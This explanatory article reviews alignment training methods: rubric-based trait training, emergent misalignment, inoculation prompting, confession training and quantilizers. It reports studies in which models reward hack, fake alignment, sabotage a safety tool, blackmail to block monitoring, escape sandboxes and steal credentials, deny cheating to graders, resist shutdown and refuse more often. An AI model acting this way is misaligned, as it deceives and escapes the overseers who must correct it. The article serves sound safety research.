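Each conversation comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the response. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and asks whether a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier is real. The rubric rewards a clear retraction and penalises invented citations. In another, a director wants the status lights on 620 working robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, and the rubric rewards choosing the lowest-risk fix over a firmware update for the whole fleet.

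The rubric scores serve as the reward in the loop. The other 95% of the training data was the standard mix. A baseline model had the same starting point and amount of compute, but trained only on standard data. The training code stays the same, so the main extra work is producing the conversations and rubrics.

### Results on other tests

On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. This gain is unsurprising because the model had trained on conversations of the same kind. The more important comparison used 53 evaluations that were not built from the trait data, covering deception, reward hacking, scheming, safety and health. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements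 and 3 regressions were statistically significant.

A control run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while training with the trait rewards improved results on seven. The gain therefore came from the rewards, and a developer who used the same conversations with the usual reward would probably see little benefit.

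In one experiment, all the trait data came from health conversations, and the researchers then tested the model on other subjects. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Test | Baseline | Health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
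| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference was not significant. The health-only model did better on 17 of the 19 tests. Fourteen improvements and one regression were significant, and the average gain across all 19 tests was 11.3 points. Conversely, a model whose trait data excluded health and science still improved on health and mental-health tests.

These experiments rule out a simple overlap of subject matter, but the tests may still measure the same qualities the training rewarded. For example, a model that learns not to invent a clinical trial and a model that declines to fake a test result may both be learning honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as part of their hypothesis.

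Surprisingly, the trait-trained model also improved at software engineering, from 23.4% to 30.5% on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, though none of the trait data targeted programming. Better habits may help with every kind of task, or the two runs may have differed for some unrelated reason. The error bars can't distinguish between these explanations because they reflect variation among test samples, not among repeated training runs. However, luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern of results, because the separate runs with and without health data both improved and the helpfulness control did not.

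### Refusals and reward hacking

The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, both on the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%) and in everyday chats (2.7% against 1.5%). To check whether refusals explained its better scores, the researchers compared the models only on prompts that neither refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average.

That average overstates the result because seven of the 20 tests are the trait tests themselves. Without them, the mean gain is about 0.06. On the tests of deceptive reasoning and scheming, it is nearly zero (−0.003 and +0.002), so refusals may account for much of the improvement there. Refusing can be the right response to a prompt that invites deception, but it isn't evidence that the model would do the task honestly.

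The evidence on reward hacking is mixed too. On the impossible coding tasks, the score rose from 0.145 to 0.364 even without refusals. But a separate analysis of the same family of tasks found that the baseline model misbehaved 49.7% of the time and the trait-trained model 47.3%, rates that Jagadeesh and colleagues describe as similar. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how one scores the behaviour.

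The researchers also checked whether the model had only become better at hiding misbehaviour. A second model read the first model's reasoning and tried to detect misbehaviour. It did at least as well after trait training as before on all three tests.

### Adversarial prompts and harmful fine-tuning

A well-behaved model may still be easy to corrupt, so the researchers began test conversations with instructions to play a bad medical adviser. Across five health and mental-health tests, these instructions lowered the baseline model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to play a helpful medical adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so trait training had not simply made the model ignore instructions. However, all five tests were in domains that the trait data covered.

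They also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

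Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. The trait training may not be the reason, because the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behaviour just as well. A run with the matched baseline would have separated the two explanations.

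Entrenching traits is also useful only if the traits are good. The researchers warn that the same process could entrench a harmful character, making it harder for developers to correct.

### Why a little data might change so much

The study grew out of research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it went on to give malicious advice and praise Nazis. Bad behaviour can spread in a similar way when a model learns to reward hack.

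Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, gives a tentative explanation in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A chatbot simulates an assistant with a certain personality. An assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise honest and kind would be very strange, with few counterparts in the text the model learned from. A generally malicious assistant is a more probable fit to the examples of sabotage, so training moves the whole personality in that direction.

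Jagadeesh and colleagues propose that the same happens with good behaviour, so that rewarding honesty in medical conversations selects an honest assistant that also behaves honestly when writing code. They looked for signs of such broad traits in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. If a few traits drive all these behaviours, a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on the others. The average rank correlation between tests was only 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but low enough that many of the behaviours could have separate causes. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly with each other.

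No independent team appears to have repeated the study. The closest test is in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026). They took a version of the open model Mistral-7B that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. The safety examples covered only harassment in some runs and only illegal acts in others. Both improved the model's results on a broad safety benchmark, including in categories the team had filtered out of the training data. This supports the idea that good behaviour spreads, but the team used supervised fine-tuning on written answers, so the model was not being optimised for reward. How well the behaviour spread also depended on which of four ethical codes had guided the answers.

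The parallel with emergent misalignment may also be weaker than it seems. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was more common in larger models and appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether explanations based on models' internal representations, including those of personas, hold beyond the datasets used to develop them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as unresolved and cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same outputs. If the spread of misalignment varies this much between models, a result from one company's models may not carry over to others.

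### What the objective still rewards

Trait training changes the reward on 5% of the prompts, but the objective is still to maximise average reward.

Suppose 5% of the prompts are trait conversations, in which honesty earns a reward of 1 and dishonesty earns 0. Another 5% are coding tasks with a flawed test, on which cheating earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.6. The other 90% are unrelated to honesty.

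| Policy | Reward from trait conversations | Reward from flawed coding tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest everywhere | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Dishonest everywhere | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest in conversation, cheats at coding | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The third policy is optimal. The trait data has changed which behaviour is best in conversations like the ones it contains, but cheating on coding tasks still gets the same reward as before. Because the objective does not reward cheating less on those tasks, any improvement there must come from how the network generalises.

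The argument for good data is also strongest here. If Evans's explanation is right, the third policy is an odd character that training is unlikely to find. Training would then realistically produce one of the first two, and would favour the honest one as long as the flawed tasks make up less than 12.5% of the prompts. On this view, arguments about the optimum of reward maximisation describe a policy that real training runs don't produce. Developers could keep the loop and concentrate on which character their data rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can strengthen good behaviour as well as cause misalignment.

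Models do sometimes learn to behave well in most contexts and badly in one. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans described a model his team had fine-tuned on recipes that were normal except for the seafood dishes, which contained harmful ingredients. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave sensible advice, but if the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The good data had confined the bad behaviour to one context without removing it. A training mix of honest conversations and exploitable coding tasks has a similar structure, and a longer run or a stronger optimiser would give the model more opportunity to learn where cheating is rewarded.

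Trait training also does not shorten the horizon over which an agent earns reward, so any existing incentives to control later states and avoid shutdown remain. The corrigibility score rose from 0.264 to 0.468, but it measures answers in written conversations. An agent that says it would accept shutdown might still resist when a long task depends on staying switched on.

### Rubric graders as a proxy

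The new reward can also be hacked, because a rubric score is still a proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this hacking to biases in the language model that grades the answers, such as a preference for long answers, flattery and self-praise.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that this happened in GRPO runs on medical and science rubrics. A stronger judge's grades for the same responses showed that the policies were learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step worked best of the settings tried, and raised the stronger judge's scores on new benchmarks by up to 3% in medicine and 7% on research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training. Either fix would fit into trait training without changing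 the rest of the loop.

Rubrics for character may be especially easy to satisfy superficially. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that models wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the grader. A rubric for transparency rewards visible statements of doubt and self-correction, which look much like those evaluations. A grader that reads only the response can't easily tell whether the doubts are real.

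The OpenAI runs show no general collapse of this kind, since scores on the independent tests were still mostly above the baseline's at the end. But the runs lasted only 200 steps, and trait data made up only 5% of the mix, so they don't show what would happen if developers trained much longer against the same rubrics.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A model can also score well on honesty tests because it has learned that graders reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could pass alignment tests and then behave differently once it believed that grading had changed or stopped.

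To measure this, the team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The second set swaps their preferences. If the first copy uses its grader's style 80% of the time and the second copy uses that same style 30% of the time, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero.

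In a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, the grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The researchers then changed the documents to say that the grader rewarded either honesty or completing the task at all costs. Which version the model was given affected its willingness to break a promise to its supervisor far more late in training than early on.

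Trait training could suppress this tendency by giving the model a settled character, or it could teach a reward-seeking model that honesty is now rewarded. Both would raise the scores that Jagadeesh and colleagues report. Their best evidence against the second explanation comes from 16 tests with prompts drawn from real use, where a model is less likely to notice that it is being tested. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, though the average gain was only 3.6 points. This doesn't settle the question, because a reward-seeking model might behave well on any prompt that resembles a graded conversation. Measuring the grader gap in the trait-trained model and its matched baseline would be a more direct test, but neither team has reported doing so.

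Benchmarks also have trouble detecting rare failures. Evans expects training on narrow good behaviour to generalise, but he told Qureshi that alignment needs extreme reliability and a very particular kind of good behaviour. With a billion users a month, a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour would affect about a million people. A test of 200 prompts would miss a failure that rare about 82% of the time, and it would almost certainly miss a failure triggered only by a specific topic, such as the sea.

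## Inoculation prompting and confession training: leaving reward hacking in place

Inoculation prompting and confession training are designed on the assumption that some rewards will be wrong and that the model will exploit them. Regularizers are used to prevent that exploitation, whereas these two methods are used to limit its consequences. Inoculation prompting is meant to keep cheating from making the rest of the model's behaviour worse, and confession training is meant to make the model admit that it cheated.

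### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to the training prompt that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a coding model can earn full reward with a program that works only on the visible tests. The developers add an instruction to write such programs, train as usual, and remove the instruction before release. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the short title *Inoculation Prompting*. One was Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, who proposed the name, and the other was Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

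Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt brings the model's existing behaviour closer to the behaviour in the training data, so training has to change the model less. The model may then learn to show the behaviour only when something like the prompt is present.

A simplified model illustrates this. Suppose the log odds that the model cheats are a without the added sentence and a + b with it, where a is the model's general tendency to cheat and b is the sentence's effect. Suppose also that a starts at −4, so the model cheats about 2% of the time, and that training continues until the log odds under the training prompt reach 4. If the sentence is present throughout training, a and b contribute equally to every cheating response, so gradient descent raises them by equal amounts.

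| Added sentence | Starting b | Cheating with it, before training | Cheating with it, after training | Cheating without it, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 98% |
| Unrelated to cheating | 0 | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| Mild permission | 3 | 27% | 98% | 18% |
| Strong instruction | 6 | 88% | 98% | 5% |

In the last row, the log odds start at 2 and have to rise by only 2, so a rises by 1, to −3. The model ends up cheating 98% of the time under its training prompt, as in every other row, but its general tendency to cheat rises less.

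The second row shows that even an unrelated sentence would help, because it absorbs half of the change. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the method's effect to using any fixed training prompt. But Tan and colleagues found that only prompts whose meaning fitted the behaviour worked.

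The last two rows match a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts which elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. They advise choosing a prompt that elicits the bad behaviour but not the skills developers want to teach, because the model would learn less of any sk ​ills the prompt also elicits.

It can be hard to find such an instruction for a model that refuses harmful requests. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues report that their prompts often failed to produce bad medical advice or broader misalignment. They wrote ten rephrasings of one prompt, and the best one told the model to play a villainous adviser.

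Inoculation prompting is one of the smallest drop-in changes, since the developer only adds a sentence to the training prompts and leaves the reward and the update alone. Cheating is still the optimal policy under those prompts. The objective doesn't score what the model does without the added sentence, so the benefit comes entirely from how the network generalises.

### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

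MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating in reinforcement learning could lead to worse behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and trained it in coding environments Anthropic used for its production models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

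The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also learned worse behavior, which the researchers had not trained it to do. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned. In one sample of its private reasoning, it planned to hide its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers behind a plausible lie about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

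After ordinary training from human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting.

Strict warnings against reward hacking led to far more misalignment, while prompts that encouraged hacking greatly reduced it. This makes sense if training selects a personality that fits the rewarded behaviour, as Evans suggests for emergent misalignment. Rewarding cheating also rewards disobeying the developers if the prompt forbids it, but not if the prompt allows it, because an obedient assistant could then cheat too.

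Anthropic later described the misaligned model in milder terms in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The report says that the misaligned model's bad behaviour was inconsistent between settings. Anthropic considered it a general tendency to misbehave rather than a coherent harmful goal.

The same report says that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in its highest-risk settings while training Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as a "backup mitigation" in the training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Before training began, Anthropic checked that model's environments for possible hacks and fixed many problems, and it also monitored the training episodes. Inoculation prompting was meant to limit the damage from hacks that got past both defences. Some flawed environments did get through the first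 check. The method's use in production shows that Anthropic thinks it is worth having, but doesn't show how much it helps in production.

### What an open replication found

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the central result with public tools. They trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers into the code.

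Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight are ratings of simulated conversations. The other two are how often the model uses blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it, and how often it invents a legal violation by a colleague to gain influence. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on this score, but those that learned to cheat with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

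This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but Jose and Stastny mention an earlier open replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Cheating caused little misalignment in many of that project's runs, so there was often little for the prompt to remove.

### The same message in documents

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the training run. Jose and Stastny therefore asked whether inoculating a model in advance could survive later training by someone else. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws in their environments. They trained the model on them and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

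The model seemed convinced, since it spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly, defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. Reinforcement learning still left it more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents or an inoculation prompt. Its individual runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The p-value was 0.008, the smallest the test could give with four runs in one group and five in the other.

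Some of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more likely to interfere with the monitoring system. The gap remained when the researchers left that measure out.

In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it used that kind of moral reasoning more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that the model learned from ordinary text.

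The example with a and b suggests another possible reason for the failure. The added sentence takes up part of what the model learns, and the developers then remove it. A belief the model learned from documents stays in it, so there is nothing to remove before release.

The experiment used one model and one environment, and 200 million tokens is far fewer than the hundreds of billions or more used in pretraining. A larger or better designed set of documents might work. But tests of the model's stated beliefs didn't predict how it would respond to later training, so developers who rely only on such tests could be misled.

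### Differences between environments

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, give another reason not to generalise from one environment, though they did not test inoculation prompting. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments where some simulated users rewarded harmful or flattering answers, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

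Larger models exploited these users less when playing a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice about a harmful habit (+0.81). They also exploited them more on political questions (+0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to details such as the role the prompt assigned and how openly the prompt described the user's weaknesses. Existing safety benchmarks mostly failed to predict which models would misbehave.

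They also argue that a model's initial good behaviour offers some protection in a loop like GRPO, because the loop can reinforce only responses that the model generates. An inoculation prompt deliberately weakens this protection by making the model generate the bad response more often, and Jose and Stastny note that this can speed up reward hacking. A developer who adds the prompt to an environment where the model would rarely have cheated may therefore cause the hacking that the prompt was meant to make harmless.

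### Behaviour hidden behind a prompt

In the example with a and b, the model trained under the strong instruction cheats 98% of the time with that instruction and 5% of the time without it. Real models show a similar pattern. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on harmful examples, then had a simulated user type the inoculation prompt back in.

They compared the usual English prompt with a new token that no user can type. They first trained the model to associate the token with the unwanted behaviour, then used it as the inoculation prompt and removed it before release. They also tested gradient routing, which sends the updates from flagged harmful examples into separate parameters that the developers delete. The table gives results for the Qwen model after training on examples of reward hacking, and lower figures are better. Training with the English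 prompt also included clean examples.

| Training | Gaming the metric without the prompt (0–100) | Misaligned answers when a user types the English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 78.4 | 30.4% |
| English prompt | 16.9 | 14.7% |
| Untypeable token | 15.4 | 1.6% |
| Gradient routing | 11.4 | 0.1% |

All three methods greatly reduced the hacking. The original Qwen model already gave misaligned answers 12% of the time under the English prompt, so inoculation with that prompt added little misalignment in this case. It added much more after training on dangerous sports advice, when the prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the untypeable token.

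When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the bad behaviour returned, so the token had hidden the behaviour without deleting it. Gradient routing does delete it, but sometimes deletes useful behaviour too. In the sports task, the developers also wanted answers to include historical background. The Gemma model included it 89% of the time with the token and 13% of the time with gradient routing.

Neither kind of inoculation worked on every behaviour. After training on conversations in which the assistant accepted users' wrong answers, Qwen accepted them 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 17.7% with the English prompt and 27.4% with the token. The English prompt made almost no difference for another model, OLMo (14.7% against 14.9%). These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, so they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. For that setting, Africa and Holmes cite a 2026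 result by Wong and colleagues that inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

Accidental triggers for bad behaviour may matter more than hostile users. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), by O'Brien, Young and colleagues, inoculated a model with several system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) built around a special "quarantine" token. On one set of tests, the misalignment score was 0.21 without any cue, 0.38 when the system prompt hinted at a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), and 0.43 when it hinted at a simulation. Telling the model it was not in quarantine often brought out the bad behaviour too. A coding agent could easily encounter the word "sandbox" in ordinary work.

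Mixing in other prompts during training narrows the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues compared putting the inoculation prompt on every example with using it on only some and giving the rest neutral or varied prompts. On average over six tasks, models trained on the mixtures leaked less of the unwanted behaviour and kept more of the wanted behaviour, though results differed between tasks.

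Longer training may also weaken the method. Wichers and colleagues reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that more passes over the data sometimes reduced the effect. This could happen in the example with a and b. If training under the strong instruction continued until the log odds reached 10 instead of 4, cheating without the instruction would rise from 5% to 50%. GRPO partly guards against this because once every response in a group cheats successfully, the scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the updates stop, as Jose and Stastny observed in their runs.

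### Is it worth leaving the hacks in?

The same observation shows a limit of inoculation prompting. When the model cheats in every response to a problem and gets full marks, training no longer teaches it anything about programming. The gold reward for those tasks stays low however well the prompt protects the model's character, so a developer who wants a model that programs better still has to fix the tests.

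Permitting cheating also makes sense only when the cheating does no harm in itself. A developer can tell a model that faking a test result is acceptable in training, because nobody depends on the result. Permitting an attack on another company's servers would be reckless.

Defenders of the method reply that developers can't find every flaw, so some hacking will happen whatever they intend. Anthropic said in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

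In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues examined what happens without such efforts by training a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The researchers recommend looking for flawed environments, monitoring training and using inoculation prompting to limit the effect of hacks that these checks miss.

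Their experiment strongly supports the claim that undetected hacks can be dangerous, but it gives weaker support for inoculation prompting as a remedy. The model looked aligned when there was no sign of a grader and misbehaved when misbehaviour would score well, so it seems to have learned to pursue reward within a task. A prompt that permits cheating may stop a model from concluding that it is malicious, but it doesn't obviously stop the model from learning to do whatever the grader rewards. A direct test would repeat the training with inoculation prompts and run the same simulated attacks.

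The method also requires developers to have some idea of what the model will learn. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026), Jose argues that if complex traits need detailed prompts, inoculation becomes much less useful to a developer who has only a general idea of what to prevent. Giving the model general permission to pass the tests by any means has worked for coding, but developers can't write an equivalent prompt for a hack they haven't imagined.

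### Confession training

Confession training lets the model keep the reward for a bad answer and adds a separate reward for admitting what was wrong with it. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). After answering, the model receives a further prompt to report how well its answer followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A grader scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

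The reward for the answer and the reward for the report have to stay separate, as the following example shows. Suppose cheating on a coding task earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.6. An accurate report earns 1. A false denial earns 1 if it fools the grader, which happens 80% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The second column of figures shows what happens if the developers also subtract 0.8 from the answer's reward whenever the model admits to cheating.

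| Behaviour | Rewards kept apart | Admission costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, accurate report | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Cheat and admit it | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Cheat and deny it | 1.8 | 1.8 |

When the task and the confession are rewarded separately, the policy that earns the most reward is to cheat and admit it. Penalizing admissions makes it more rewarding to cheat and lie about it, because the grader misses most lies. The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but it discourages only admissions.

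The example also shows that an imperfect grader can be enough if it scores the truth higher than a lie on average, so that admitting a violation is the easiest way to get a high score. This assumption could fail if a model found a style of report that the grader always accepted, because the honesty reward is also a proxy that training can exploit.

Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it for invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking in situations unlike those in training. The model often confessed when it misbehaved, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. OpenAI reported that, averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases.

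That figure counts missed violations as a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. A rate of 4.4% would mean that a model failed to report about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth. A developer who relies on confessions to catch violations needs to know the share that go unreported. Some unreported violations will be honest mistakes, since a model can't report an error it hasn't noticed.

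Confession training takes more work than inoculation prompting. The loop has to generate a report as a second output, grade it and apply the resulting reward only to the report's tokens. But these steps can be added to an ordinary loop, and they don't change which answers earn the most reward. The model has the same incentive as before to exploit a faulty test, avoid shutdown or control later states, but developers can use its reports to reject bad answers, warn users or find the flawed environments.

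The two methods also rely on different assumptions about the model. Inoculation prompting works only if learning to cheat leaves the model's wider character intact. A model that had come to care only about its score could still confess honestly, as long as it expected someone to grade the confession. Confession training can therefore help where inoculation fails, but such a model would have no reason to stay honest once it believed nobody was grading its confessions.

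## Quantilizers and Scientist AI: objectives that give up reward maximisation

Quantilizers and Scientist AI give up reward maximisation, whereas inoculation prompting and confession training keep it and try to limit the damage from a flawed reward. A quantilizer uses a score to choose among actions but caps how strongly it can favour any of them. Scientist AI, which nobody has yet built in full, would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers.

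### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group. Her paper's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash.

The designer starts with a base distribution γ over plans, such as the plans experienced traders would propose. The designer has to trust that a plan drawn at random from γ will rarely do serious harm. The quantilizer ranks the plans by estimated reward and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it draws from the best-scoring 1%, choosing each plan in proportion to how often the traders would choose it, whereas a maximiser would always take the highest-scoring plan.

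Let c(a) be the true cost of plan a, which is never negative. The designer doesn't need to know it. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer gives each plan the probability γ(a)/q, because it scales the traders' probabilities up until they sum to 1. Plans below the cut-off get zero, and a plan that straddles the cut-off gets something in between. So π_q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every plan. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

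Σ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

No other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If a policy made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the traders do, a cost function that is nonzero only for that plan would break the bound. The quantilizer maximises expected score under this cap by giving the highest-scoring plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the probability runs out.

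Suppose careful traders cause a crash with one plan in a million, and careless traders with one in 1,000. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| q | Average score | Highest possible crash risk, careful traders | Highest possible crash risk, careless traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the traders) | 50 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 0.1% | 100% |

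If a crash costs a billion dollars, the careful traders' plans have an expected cost of $1,000 each, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most $100,000. The expected cost reaches this limit when the plans that cause crashes also score highest, in which case a maximiser would cause a crash every time.

In this example, most of the gain in score comes before q falls below 0.1, so a designer would have little reason to lower it further. If a few rare plans were far better than the rest, the designer would be more tempted to do so.

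The guarantee is stronger than a limit on KL divergence because it applies to each plan separately, while KL divergence is an average over plans. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer's KL divergence from the careful traders is at most 6.9 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 6.9 nats could cause a crash 55% of the time, while the quantilizer's risk is at most 0.1%.

### What the base distribution has to provide

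The last column of the table shows that the bound gives little protection when the base is unsafe. This matters because the obvious base for a language model is another language model. In the case described earlier, a model that predicts a trusted person well still assigns 1% probability to an act the person would never perform. A quantilizer built on that model with q = 0.01 could perform the act every time.

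The cap also has to apply to whole plans. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, which makes the bound useless. But whole plans for long tasks are much harder to sample and score than single actions.

Another difficulty is that costs in the proof are never negative, so benefits can't offset harms. Suppose every plan has large side effects, half of them good and half bad. The traders' good and bad effects cancel out on average, but their expected harm is still large, and the proof guarantees only that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs. The bound is useful for limited tasks in which ordinary behaviour is nearly harmless.

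A quantilizer also gives up performance, because the cap on how often it chooses disastrous plans applies to brilliant ones too. If the traders would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses it at most once in 1,000.

### Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling, which developers already use, is close to a quantilizer. It draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. A response can be selected only if it appears among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability under the base distribution. The cost bound therefore holds with n in place of 1/q.

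For the same bound, best-of-n scores slightly lower than a quantilizer. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, the best of 100 samples averages about 99.0, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 99.5. About 37% of the time, none of the 100 samples is in the top 1%. A developer can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 1,000 responses and picking at random from the top ten. The bound is then 1,000/10 = 100, because a response is expected to appear 1,000γ(a) times and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection.

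The guarantee weakens as developers increase n to get higher scores. Gao and colleagues used values of n up to 60,000. At n = 60,000, an exploit that the base produces once in 60,000 responses appears among the samples about 63% of the time, and if it has the highest proxy reward, it is selected whenever it appears.

Training the model on its selected responses weakens the bound further. If a developer fine-tunes the model on its best-of-100 responses, then repeats this twice, starting each time from the new model, the bound rises to 100³, or a million, even if the model learns each distribution perfectly. A real network learns imperfectly, so it may also give some responses more probability than the bound allows. With more rounds, the procedure approaches ordinary reward maximisation.

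Although a quantilizer gives up reward maximisation, it can still reuse an existing model and an existing reward model. It needs no new training if the developer selects among responses after the model has generated them. But it has to leave out the repeated updating that makes reinforcement learning powerful.

### The case against repairing reward maximisation

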